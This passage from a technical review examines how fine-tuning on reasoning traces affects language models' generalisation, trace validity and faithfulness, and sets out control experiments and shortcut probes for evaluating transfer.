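| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
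| Supervised, on traces | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0. The index values for other reasoning also seem to be wrong. The paper gives 68.6 for the supervised version and 79.6 for reinforcement learning, but its scores imply about 86 and 84. Recalculated from those scores, the index shows no advantage for reinforcement learning on other reasoning.

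ACPBench largely determines the index. On the other three benchmarks, the supervised version averages 37.5, barely above the 36.6 it started with, while the reinforcement-learning version averages 46.2.

The difference on non-reasoning tasks is larger still. The supervised model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on a test of telling facts from invented statements. Guessing should score far higher, so many of its outputs probably lacked an answer in the required form. When Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email, the supervised model filled its output with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem.

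Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, had reached a similar conclusion by changing the rules of a task after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

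| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 would be expected if the model kept giving compass directions. Such a model has learned to use them even when instructed otherwise, but it may still be able to navigate. Chu and colleagues also found supervised fine-tuning useful as a first stage, because it stabilises the model's output format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

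Ye and colleagues reply that LIMO's gains on unfamiliar examinations contradict the claim that supervised fine-tuning mainly leads to memorisation. Hochlehnert and colleagues find that supervised models generalise better than those trained with reinforcement learning. Oat-Zero-7B, a reinforcement-learning model, rose from 20.7 to 28.0 on AIME24 but only from 8.7 to 8.8 on AIME25, whereas the supervised model s1.1-7B improved on both. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better in models that read both text and images, but notes that supervised training on distilled traces sometimes matches or beats it. The paper proposes filtering the training data to close the gap.

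The teams use "generalise" to mean different things, so their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested new problems in the same subject, where long traces help. Chu and colleagues trained on one narrow task and then changed what counted as a correct output. Huan and colleagues included tasks that need a short, direct reply. Supervised fine-tuning seems to do worst when the new task requires a different form of answer from the one the model was trained to give.

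### The same thousand traces on newer models

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on the s1.1 traces as a baseline for their own method. All four models already wrote long reasoning traces before this training. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. LiveCodeBench is a set of 713 programming problems.

| Model | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
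|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.3 → 56.0 | 62.7 → 50.4 | 66.2 → 69.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 37.9 → 39.4 | 37.3 → 39.2 | 53.5 → 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 46.9 → 53.3 | 49.3 → 57.1 | 60.6 → 61.1 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 51.7 → 64.8 | 56.7 → 65.7 | 60.6 → 63.6 |

The 2025 scores are dated. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 71.3 on AIME25 before any extra training, while s1.1-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, scored 50.0.

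The value of a trace also depends on the model that learns from it. The same 1,000 examples raised R1-Distill-32B's AIME25 score by 13 points and lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's by 15. The R1-Distill models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the new traces were in a familiar style. Length may matter too, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average output on AIME25 fell from about 21,000 tokens to 12,000 after fine-tuning. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

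In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. Training a reasoning model on a different model's traces could make it worse. To avoid this, they kept the recorded actions but had the model write its own reasoning for them. They also selected 10,000 informative and varied steps from a set of 52,000.

With this method, Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks it had not trained on, rose from 16.4% to 21.2%. Ordinary training on all 52,000 steps gave 17.7%. The unfamiliar websites and actions make this a harder test of transfer than a mathematics examination. However, the gain comes from several changes at once.

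### When fine-tuning removes the trace

Many organisations adapt a reasoning model to their own subject with questions and answers that contain no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested what this does to the model's own traces. They count a trace as valid if it is complete, is not empty and can be separated from the answer, even if it is incorrect.

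Four models of seven or eight billion parameters were fine-tuned on chemistry questions. Each training response had a short explanation and an answer, but no separate reasoning trace. One version of the data had an empty reasoning block before each response, and the other had no block. The table shows the share of valid traces on new chemistry questions after training.

| Model | Empty block | No block |
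|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | About 60% | About 60% |

Accuracy kept rising for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, to between 50% and 57%, while their valid traces disappeared. The adaptation would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the answers. The models may still have included explanations in their answers, as the training responses did, even without a separate trace.

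The damage spread to a subject outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with empty blocks produced valid traces only 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% with a valid trace and 80% overall, so its accuracy without one must have been about 53% ((0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40). The model could still reason well on these problems, but did so less often. It may also have failed to produce valid traces more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference in accuracy.

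A simple change to the training prevents much of this loss. Fine-tuning normally trains the model to reproduce every token in an example, including an empty reasoning block. Twist and colleagues excluded the empty block from the training objective, so the model still learned the answers but was not directly trained to skip its reasoning. This kept valid traces common on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and raised Llama-R1-8B's share of valid traces on chemistry from 0% without a block to 62%.

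Adding traces from another model, GPT-5-mini, worked even better for Llama-R1-8B, which then produced valid traces nearly every time. It failed for Olmo-3-7B, whose share of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%, compared with 69% when the training ignored the empty block. The study used only 256 questions from each benchmark and two training runs, so small differences are unreliable. The gap for Olmo-3-7B, however, is too large to be explained by which questions were sampled.

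## What the annotated traces contribute

There are two competing explanations for why fine-tuning on about a thousand traces works. The traces may teach the model reasoning steps that it could not carry out before, or they may elicit steps that it could already carry out after pretraining, so that it uses them more often. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured elicitation for s1. If they are right, a good score on a new dataset mostly reflects the pretraining text rather than the traces.

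Researchers can partly separate the two by changing the traces and training again.

| Change | Prediction if traces teach | Prediction if traces elicit |
|---|---|---|
| Many more traces | Scores keep rising | Scores level off early |
| Traces by a stronger model instead of the model's own | Scores rise | Little change, or a fall |
| Wrong steps or answers | Scores fall | Little change if the form stays the same |
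| A base model that knows little about the subject | Still a clear gain | Little gain |

These predictions are rough. A model might learn one useful habit, such as checking its results, from a few hundred traces, and its scores would then level off early even though the habit was new.

### What the model could do before fine-tuning

A more direct test of elicitation is to give the untuned model several attempts at each problem. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned eight models on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They let the untuned models attempt each OlympiadBench problem up to 128 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. One answer from a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of the problems in eight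 attempts, gained little from the traces. Both results are consistent with elicitation, as is the low score of the older Qwen model that Ye and colleagues trained on LIMO's examples.

*Hint Tuning* offers a different kind of evidence, from an attempt to make reasoning models write less without losing accuracy. Fan and colleagues had each model write its own traces for the s1 questions, then split the traces into episodes wherever the model stopped to check or reconsider. They showed the opening episodes to a related model that does not write long traces, adding more until it answered correctly, and trained the reasoning model on only that much of the trace. On competition problems, a few early episodes were often enough. Fan and colleagues conclude that these hints activated a latent ability in the related model. But an opening episode may contain the key idea, in which case the hint supplied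 part of the solution.

### More traces, or traces from another model

*Hint Tuning* also reports a plateau at about 1,000 traces. On AIME24, R1-Distill-7B scored 50.0% after training on 200 traces, 52.5% after 1,000 and 51.6% after 2,000. This is weak evidence for elicitation, because the model scored 53.8% before this training. The extra traces mainly shortened its output, from an average of 16,400 tokens with 200 traces to 9,900 with 1,000.

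Where fine-tuning does raise accuracy, the gains level off less completely. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 16,000 traces raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2 to 69.4, and sets of up to 64,000 traces raised it further.

Fan and colleagues also compared a model's own traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. After training on its own traces, the model solved 15 of 30 problems on AIME25 and 16 of 30 on HMMT25, another mathematics competition. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, it solved 13 and 8. But in another run on external traces, it solved 14 and 15, nearly as many as with its own. The untuned model solved 22 and 12, so every tuned version did worse on AIME25. There are too few problems to show whether a model learns better from its own traces.

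### Wrong answers and flawed steps

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training traces: correct solutions written by people, solutions by Gemma-2-27B that reached the right answer, and solutions by the same model that reached a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of test problems that smaller models solved after training on each kind. There are no human-written solutions for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

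| Training traces | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B, MATH | Gemma-2-2B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 29 | 39 | 17 | – |
| Model, right answer | 38 | 58 | 23 | 36 |
| Model, wrong answer | 40 | 59 | 19 | 16 |

On GSM8K, training on traces with wrong answers beat training on correct human ones by 11 and 20 points, far more than chance would explain with 1,319 test problems. The lead on MATH is only about ten problems out of 500. All these figures use each model's best score from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

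Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, model-written text is closer to what the smaller model would write itself, so it is easier to learn from. They tested this by having Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions, which raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 17% to 20%. Second, a solution with a wrong answer may still contain good reasoning. In a sample of ten such solutions by Gemma-2-27B, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

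A wrong answer is therefore a poor indicator of wrong reasoning. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The benefit of training shrank and then disappeared as the share of these traces grew. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH before training, 18% after training with a quarter of the traces flawed in this way, 14% with half, and 8% with all of them.

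Li and colleagues damaged traces in more ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces generated by another Qwen model, then repeated the training with altered versions of those traces. Each score below is an average over the same four mathematics benchmarks. The published average for the untuned model is 56.7, but its four benchmark scores average 54.2.

| Training traces | Average score |
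|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers or garbled arithmetic reduced performance only slightly, unless every digit was random. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain from training. Models trained on shuffled steps copied both the surface wording and the disorder of the traces. Over 92% of their outputs began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

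Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters and their "content", meaning local details, does not. Training on steps from other problems left the model about ten points worse than before, even though those steps were fluent and individually sound. The model seems to learn to write long, connected attempts at problems, using mathematics from its earlier training. That is closer to elicitation than to teaching, although the habit of writing such attempts may itself be new.

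The measured benefit of the traces also depends on the baseline. They added 12 points over the untuned model and 17 over a model trained on the same problems with the steps deleted.

### Correct and incorrect traces in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports the experiment closest to explanation datasets. Each question came with a passage or a list of facts. One question is where a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of question ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, but the correct answer still follows. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on about 3,800 to 5,000 examples from each dataset and tested them on other questions from the same dataset.

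| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

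Correct traces clearly beat answers alone in only one of the seven rows. Even that result is doubtful, because the model trained on answers alone scored just 3.4%, which suggests it was failing for some reason other than the lack of traces, perhaps by answering in the wrong form. Without the answers-only runs, a developer might have credited the traces for scores that training on answers alone could produce.

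The comparison between correct and incorrect traces is less reliable. On CoTemp QA, models trained on incorrect traces still named the relevant fact 57% to 75% of the time. That would be odd if every training trace had named an irrelevant fact, so either some traces were partly right or the scoring was lenient. On bAbI, the figure was 0%, as expected. Training on incorrect traces there lowered Llama's score by about eight points but didn't lower Qwen's.

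Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces for CoTemp QA, and all but one model reached its best accuracy with them. Yet 25 people rated those traces 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, while another 25 rated the short correct traces 4.9. The traces that help a model most may therefore be poor explanations for readers.

### Models with no pretraining

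All these experiments began with pretrained models, whose training text is mostly unknown. A model trained from random parameters has no earlier ability to elicit, so whatever it can do comes from the training the researchers gave it.

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models of about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. In one task, the model had to output the brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. The trace repeatedly deletes a shallower pair until only this path remains. In the other, it had to find the largest group of neighbouring pairs with nothing inside them. Valle and Reid left some depths or group sizes out of training and tested on those. They also replaced the traces with dots to check whether extra tokens alone would help. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs, averaged over ten runs.

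| Values left out of training | Path: no trace | Path: trace | Path: dots | Group: no trace | Group: trace | Group: dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 4.3 | 85.8 | 97.1 | 29.1 |
| High | 50.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| Low | 39.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 11.3 |

The traces helped the models handle unseen values in the middle and high ranges, and the dots were much worse than no trace at all. This is good evidence that the content of traces can teach a procedure, but the procedure does not always transfer. When the low values were missing from training, the test required traces with many more steps than the models had seen. Traces also made the path task harder.

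Variety in the training data also mattered. Models trained without traces on strings of a single depth solved 99.8% of new strings of that depth, but no strings of the same length but a different depth. Valle and Reid did not repeat this test with traces, so it is unclear whether traces could make up for a lack of variety.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 examples to find a path through a maze. Each trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. In the swapped condition, every maze kept its correct path but got the trace of a different maze. They later repeated the experiment with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B and 50,000 examples. In both experiments, the training mazes had no loops. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

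| Model and training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, answers only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

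Models trained from scratch did as well with swapped traces as with correct ones. Elicitation cannot explain their rise from 10% to 83%, because they had no earlier abilities to elicit. They also cannot have learned to solve a maze by following relevant steps, because the steps belonged to another maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace can act as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, even if a person cannot make sense of it. Longer outputs also give the model more computation before it answers, and swapped traces still contain general information about how searches and mazes look.

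The Qwen3-8B results are different, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Swapped traces were no better than answers alone, except for a negligible difference on a fourth kind of maze where all versions did badly. Correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors, so the content of the traces helped this pretrained model on one new kind of maze. Tests on familiar mazes alone would not have shown this.

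The bracket and maze studies used different controls, which may explain part of their disagreement. A swapped trace is still an orderly search, while a row of dots contains no information. The bracket traces also end with a line that nearly gives the answer, so their content leaves the model less to work out than the maze traces do. Running both controls on both tasks would help to resolve the disagreement. Neither study used a small training set, so their results show what traces can do, but not how much a model can learn from a thousand of them.

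### Whether the trace produced the answer

Even when training on traces improves a model's answers, the trace it writes for a question may not show how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Faithfulness is separate from validity, because a model can rely on a faulty argument or write a sound one that it did not use.

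The maze models' traces did not always correspond to their final paths. About 8% of the outputs from the model trained on correct traces contained a valid search followed by a path that did not match it. In a separate test of difficulty, 88% of the correct paths on mazes like those in training had a valid trace, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the tokens in a trace may store the state of a computation even when their ordinary English meaning does not describe that computation.

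The usual test of faithfulness is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where the answer follows mechanically from the intermediate working. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a checklist and adds up the points. If the researchers change an item from true to false, they know what the new total should be. They tested 12 models on four tasks and counted how often the answer matched the working before and after the edit.

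The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own checklist 83% of the time, and 70% of the time it also matched the edited one. When the task was to predict a short program's output, these figures were 74% and 16%. The model could work out the output from the code without using the written steps. A system could similarly bypass the explanation of a science question, especially when it already has the answer.

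The models in this study followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that fixed them, even though ignoring an edit can be sensible if it introduces an error. The corrections applied only to questions where the model's own working had been wrong, and these may have been harder. Having an external program do the last step largely removed the problem. FAME has a similar safeguard, since its program picks the answer whose tree scores best.

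A model might also follow an edited trace because it reads the new text, even if it would normally have relied on something else. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by leaving the text unchanged and replacing the model's activations at a step it had written. The replacements came from a run in which that step named something else. The questions were chains of two to six lookups among invented names, so the answer that should follow from the replacement was predictable.

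For Qwen3-4B, the swap produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a swap at a random place. Editing the text produced it 88.2% of the time, so text editing somewhat overstated how much the model used its written steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less as the chains grew longer, and the rate fell from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six. These tasks are much simpler than a science explanation, and the study covers only two small models.

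The results also depend on which traces researchers include. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts one step and cuts off everything after it, also keeps only correctly answered questions and describes this as standard practice. This filter helps separate unfaithful reasoning from failure, but it leaves out the questions a model struggles with most. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) instead scores every trace. It also includes a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the meaning, to test whether a model is responding to the new content or only to the fact that the text changed.

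In another test, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) rewords a trace or inserts a plausible wrong step. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts a hint at the start of the trace, and the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. The paper then asks the model why its answer changed.

### Control runs for a transfer study

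A study that attributes a transfer score to annotated traces should also train the same base model on altered versions of the data. The table lists the most useful of these runs and what it would mean if each matched the score of the model trained on real traces.

| Comparison | What a matching score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The untuned model, with the same prompt and scoring | Fine-tuning added nothing |
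| The same questions with answers only | The gain came from practice with the questions and the form of the answers |
| Whole traces swapped between questions | The model needs text of this kind, but not steps that fit the question |
| Steps shuffled within each trace | The order of the argument does not matter |
| Thoroughly wrong traces with right answers | The truth of the steps does not matter |
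| Dots of the same length | Extra tokens are enough |
| The best of several attempts by the untuned model | The ability was probably there already |

If a team can do only two extra training runs, the best choice is to train one model on answers only and another on swapped traces. Training on answers only gives the baseline that training with traces has to beat. Swapped traces keep the length and style but remove the connection to the question. Wrong traces need more care, because someone should read a sample to confirm that the reasoning is wrong, and the same author or model should write both the wrong and the correct traces so that they don't also differ in style.

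Every control needs a score on the target dataset, because Qwen3-8B's three versions scored within two points of each other on familiar mazes but more than 20 points apart on new ones. The target dataset also needs enough questions to show a difference, so neither AIME, with 30 problems, nor eOBQA, with 79, is enough on its own.

For systems trained on entailment trees, the equivalent of answers-only training is to train on which facts belong to each tree, without the steps or intermediate conclusions. If a system trained this way ranked eQASC's chains as well as one trained on full trees, the tree structure would have contributed nothing to the transfer score. The published transfer tests of METGEN, FAME and SEER do not include this comparison, although training a model the size of T5-large on 1,313 examples would take little computing power.

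## Checking whether the score could be earned without reasoning

A model can learn a shortcut even from sound reasoning traces. If the shortcut also works on the target dataset, the model will keep its score there without using the intended reasoning, and control runs that only change the training data may not reveal this. Developers can look for shortcuts by changing the test instead. For each possible shortcut, they build a version of the test where it fails.

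### Word overlap

Every chain in eQASC has some word overlap, because the candidate search requires it. The amount of overlap also predicts validity, since the search score alone gives an AUC of 0.74. A classifier could therefore do fairly well on eQASC by counting shared words.

The classifiers beat the search score on eOBQA, which is some evidence that they learned more than this, but a direct test would be better.

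The sponge example suggests one. The hypothesis "Sponges eat krill and plankton" has four content words. The valid chain about filter feeders contains all four, and so does the invalid chain about whales, so a system that only counted words from the hypothesis would score them equally. A developer can collect many such pairs:

1. For each question, pair a valid chain with an invalid one that contains the same number of words from the hypothesis.
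2. Keep the pair only if the two facts in each chain also share the same number of words with each other. The sponge pair fails this check, because the valid chain's facts share "filter feeders" and the invalid chain's facts share only "animals".
3. Count how often the system scores the valid chain higher.

A system that only counted overlapping words would score 50%. With 400 pairs from different questions, the 95% interval is about five points either way, so a score of 60% would be good evidence that the system uses something besides overlap.

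### Hiding part of the input

A two-fact explanation tests reasoning only if the system has to connect the facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this was true of HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, and the answer depends on two of them. One question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph gives 1947 as the year the Cold War started, and another mentions that India became independent that year. But no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent at a stated time, so a system can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started.

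Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and measure it as follows:

1. Remove one of the two necessary paragraphs, and record the system's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the other, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident answer. If it is correct, the system could have answered without connecting the paragraphs.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 of those points required it to combine paragraphs, about the same as for a much simpler network. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that network therefore came from disconnected reasoning, which doesn't combine paragraphs. To check their method, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, its score hardly changed under the probe.

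Longer explanations need more runs because a set of n facts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. The average entailment tree has between four and five facts, and four facts give seven splits. The probe counts a question as solvable by disconnected reasoning if any split works.

The probe can be unfair to a model that already knows the hidden fact. Removing "sponges are filter feeders" has little effect if the model learned it in pretraining, and current models know far more than XLNet did. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a second test that reduces it, in which the system must also judge whether the supplied facts are sufficient. Each question appears once with both necessary paragraphs and twice with one missing, and the system gets credit only if all three judgements are right, so always answering "sufficient" scores zero. XLNet trained specifically to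 use disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original test and 40.7 on this one.

The same idea would work on eQASC. A developer could rank the chains once with the hypothesis hidden, and once by scoring each fact alone and giving the chain the higher of its two facts' scores. A system that still ranks well without the hypothesis cannot be checking whether the facts support it. It may have learned to rank well-formed sentences higher, since some of the web text in eQASC is garbled. Jhamtani and Clark do not report either test.

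Changing the order of the supplied facts takes even less work, and the order should not matter. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved arithmetic problems in a fixed template but failed when the premises came in random order. Developers can also check the intermediate answers to see where the reasoning goes wrong. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with an annotated answer for every step. The annotation took more than 300 hours, or at least 19 minutes per question, which is close to EntailmentBank's 20 minutes.

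### Changing the wording

A system might recognise familiar phrases without following the argument. To test for this, Jhamtani and Clark built eQASC-perturbed from valid chains in eQASC's test set. Crowdworkers changed a word or phrase that appeared in at least two of a chain's sentences, for example replacing "amphibians" with "frogs", and kept the chain valid. This produced 855 edited chains. A consistent classifier should judge each one as it judged the original.

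The paper compares a classifier that reads the full wording of each chain with one that reads a generalised version containing variables. To generalise a chain, a program labels each word's part of speech and finds nouns that occur in at least two sentences. It then replaces each of these nouns, and any matching adjectives and articles before it, with a variable. The valid sponge chain becomes "X eat Y, and Z are X, so Z eat Y".

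The classifier with variables gave exactly the same probability before and after the edit for 40.8% of the chains (about 349). The full-wording classifier did so for 0.23% (two chains).

Exact equality is a harsh measure because a change from 0.914 to 0.913 counts as a failure, even though the classifier still classifies the chain as valid. BERT's output depends on every word in its input, so a new word will nearly always change it slightly. The 0.23% is therefore not evidence that the full-wording classifier is unreliable. In the two published examples, its probability changed by 0.21 and 0.11, and even those changes may not have altered the classification.

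The variable form also guarantees part of the result. One original chain states that a tadpole changes into a frog and that the frog is a totem of metamorphosis, so tadpoles undergo metamorphosis. The edit changes "metamorphosis" to "transformation" in both places. Both versions become the same string of variables, so the classifier must give the same output. Jhamtani and Clark remark that the result is perhaps expected from the design. The other published example is more informative because it changes the verb "destroy" to "decimate". The program replaces only noun phrases, so this edit stays in the classifier's input. The variable classifier's probability still changed by 0.00, although rounding could hide a small change.

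Reporting how often the verdict changes would be more useful, with separate figures for edits that the variables remove and edits that they leave in place. The test also needs edits that break the chain. All the chains in eQASC-perturbed are valid, so a classifier that gave every chain a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent on it. If "sponges are filter feeders" became "sponges are soft animals", the chain would no longer support the hypothesis and its score should fall.

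Using variables can also remove information needed to judge a chain. The chain about proteins, cells and nuclei becomes the same string of variables as the one about particulates, smog and ozone, so the variable classifier has to give both the same score, although crowdworkers accepted the first and rejected the second. In a sample of 100 serious errors, such over-generalisation accounted for about 45% of the invalid chains that the classifier scored high and about 40% of the valid chains that it scored low.

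The label on the chain about cells is doubtful. A protein in a cell is not necessarily in the nucleus, but some proteins are, and workers who knew this may have overlooked the gap in the argument. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore come from labels that reflect whether the hypothesis is true rather than how strong the argument is.

### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a shortcut that is harder to spot. They used logic problems made of simple facts and rules, such as "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil". The model must decide whether a statement, such as "Alice is evil", can be proved. The answer doesn't depend on what the adjectives mean, so outside knowledge does not help. They also showed that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved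 every problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on two sets of problems. In the facts-first set, a program chose random facts and rules and worked out which statements followed. In the labels-first set, it picked which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem of this kind. The table shows accuracy by number of reasoning steps. Guessing would give 50%.

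| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts-first | Facts-first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Facts-first | Labels-first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Facts-first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels-first, slightly altered | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The same logic applies however the problems are sampled, so a model that had learned it would not fail when the sampling method changed. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Each extra rule adds another way to prove a statement, so statements are more often provable in problems with more rules. In the facts-first set, 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules have the answer "true".

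A developer can stop such a feature from predicting the answer by discarding examples until each value of the feature has equal numbers of true and false answers. If a share p of the examples with a given value has the more common answer, only a share 2(1 − p) of them can stay. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, 339 remained. Training on a balanced set raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The shortcut had therefore caused some of the failure, but much of it remained.

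Balancing several features at once soon becomes impractical. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many examples. Among those whose average rule length also falls within a narrow range, 97.5% are true, and balancing takes 20 times as many. If the number of rules is fixed too, 99.1% are true, and balancing takes about 56 times as many. Many other features are possible, and some may be too complex for anyone to identify.

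Explanation datasets surely contain such patterns too, and matching chains on word overlap removes only one of them. A more practical safeguard is to test on datasets whose creators and construction methods differ from those of the training data. eQASC and eOBQA do not provide this safeguard for Jhamtani and Clark's classifiers, because the same team built both datasets in the same way.

### Written reasoning under controlled shifts

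BERT answers without writing any steps, so the logic experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would transfer better. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The task uses two operations, one that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and one that moves the first letter to the end. The model receives a string and two operations to apply in turn, which can be the same, and writes the intermediate string as its trace, followed by the final string. For example, moving the first letter of APPLE to the end twice gives PPLEA and then PLEAP.

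The models scored 100% on pairs of operations they had seen in training. In one experiment, the training data included every pair except two moves in a row. On that pair, the models' traces were always right, but only 0.01% of their final answers were. In another experiment, the models trained on two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. Their answers were always right even though their traces were always wrong, because both orders give the same final string. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

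In a blog post, Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, raises three objections:

- The model he describes has only about 600,000 parameters, which may be too few for reasoning.
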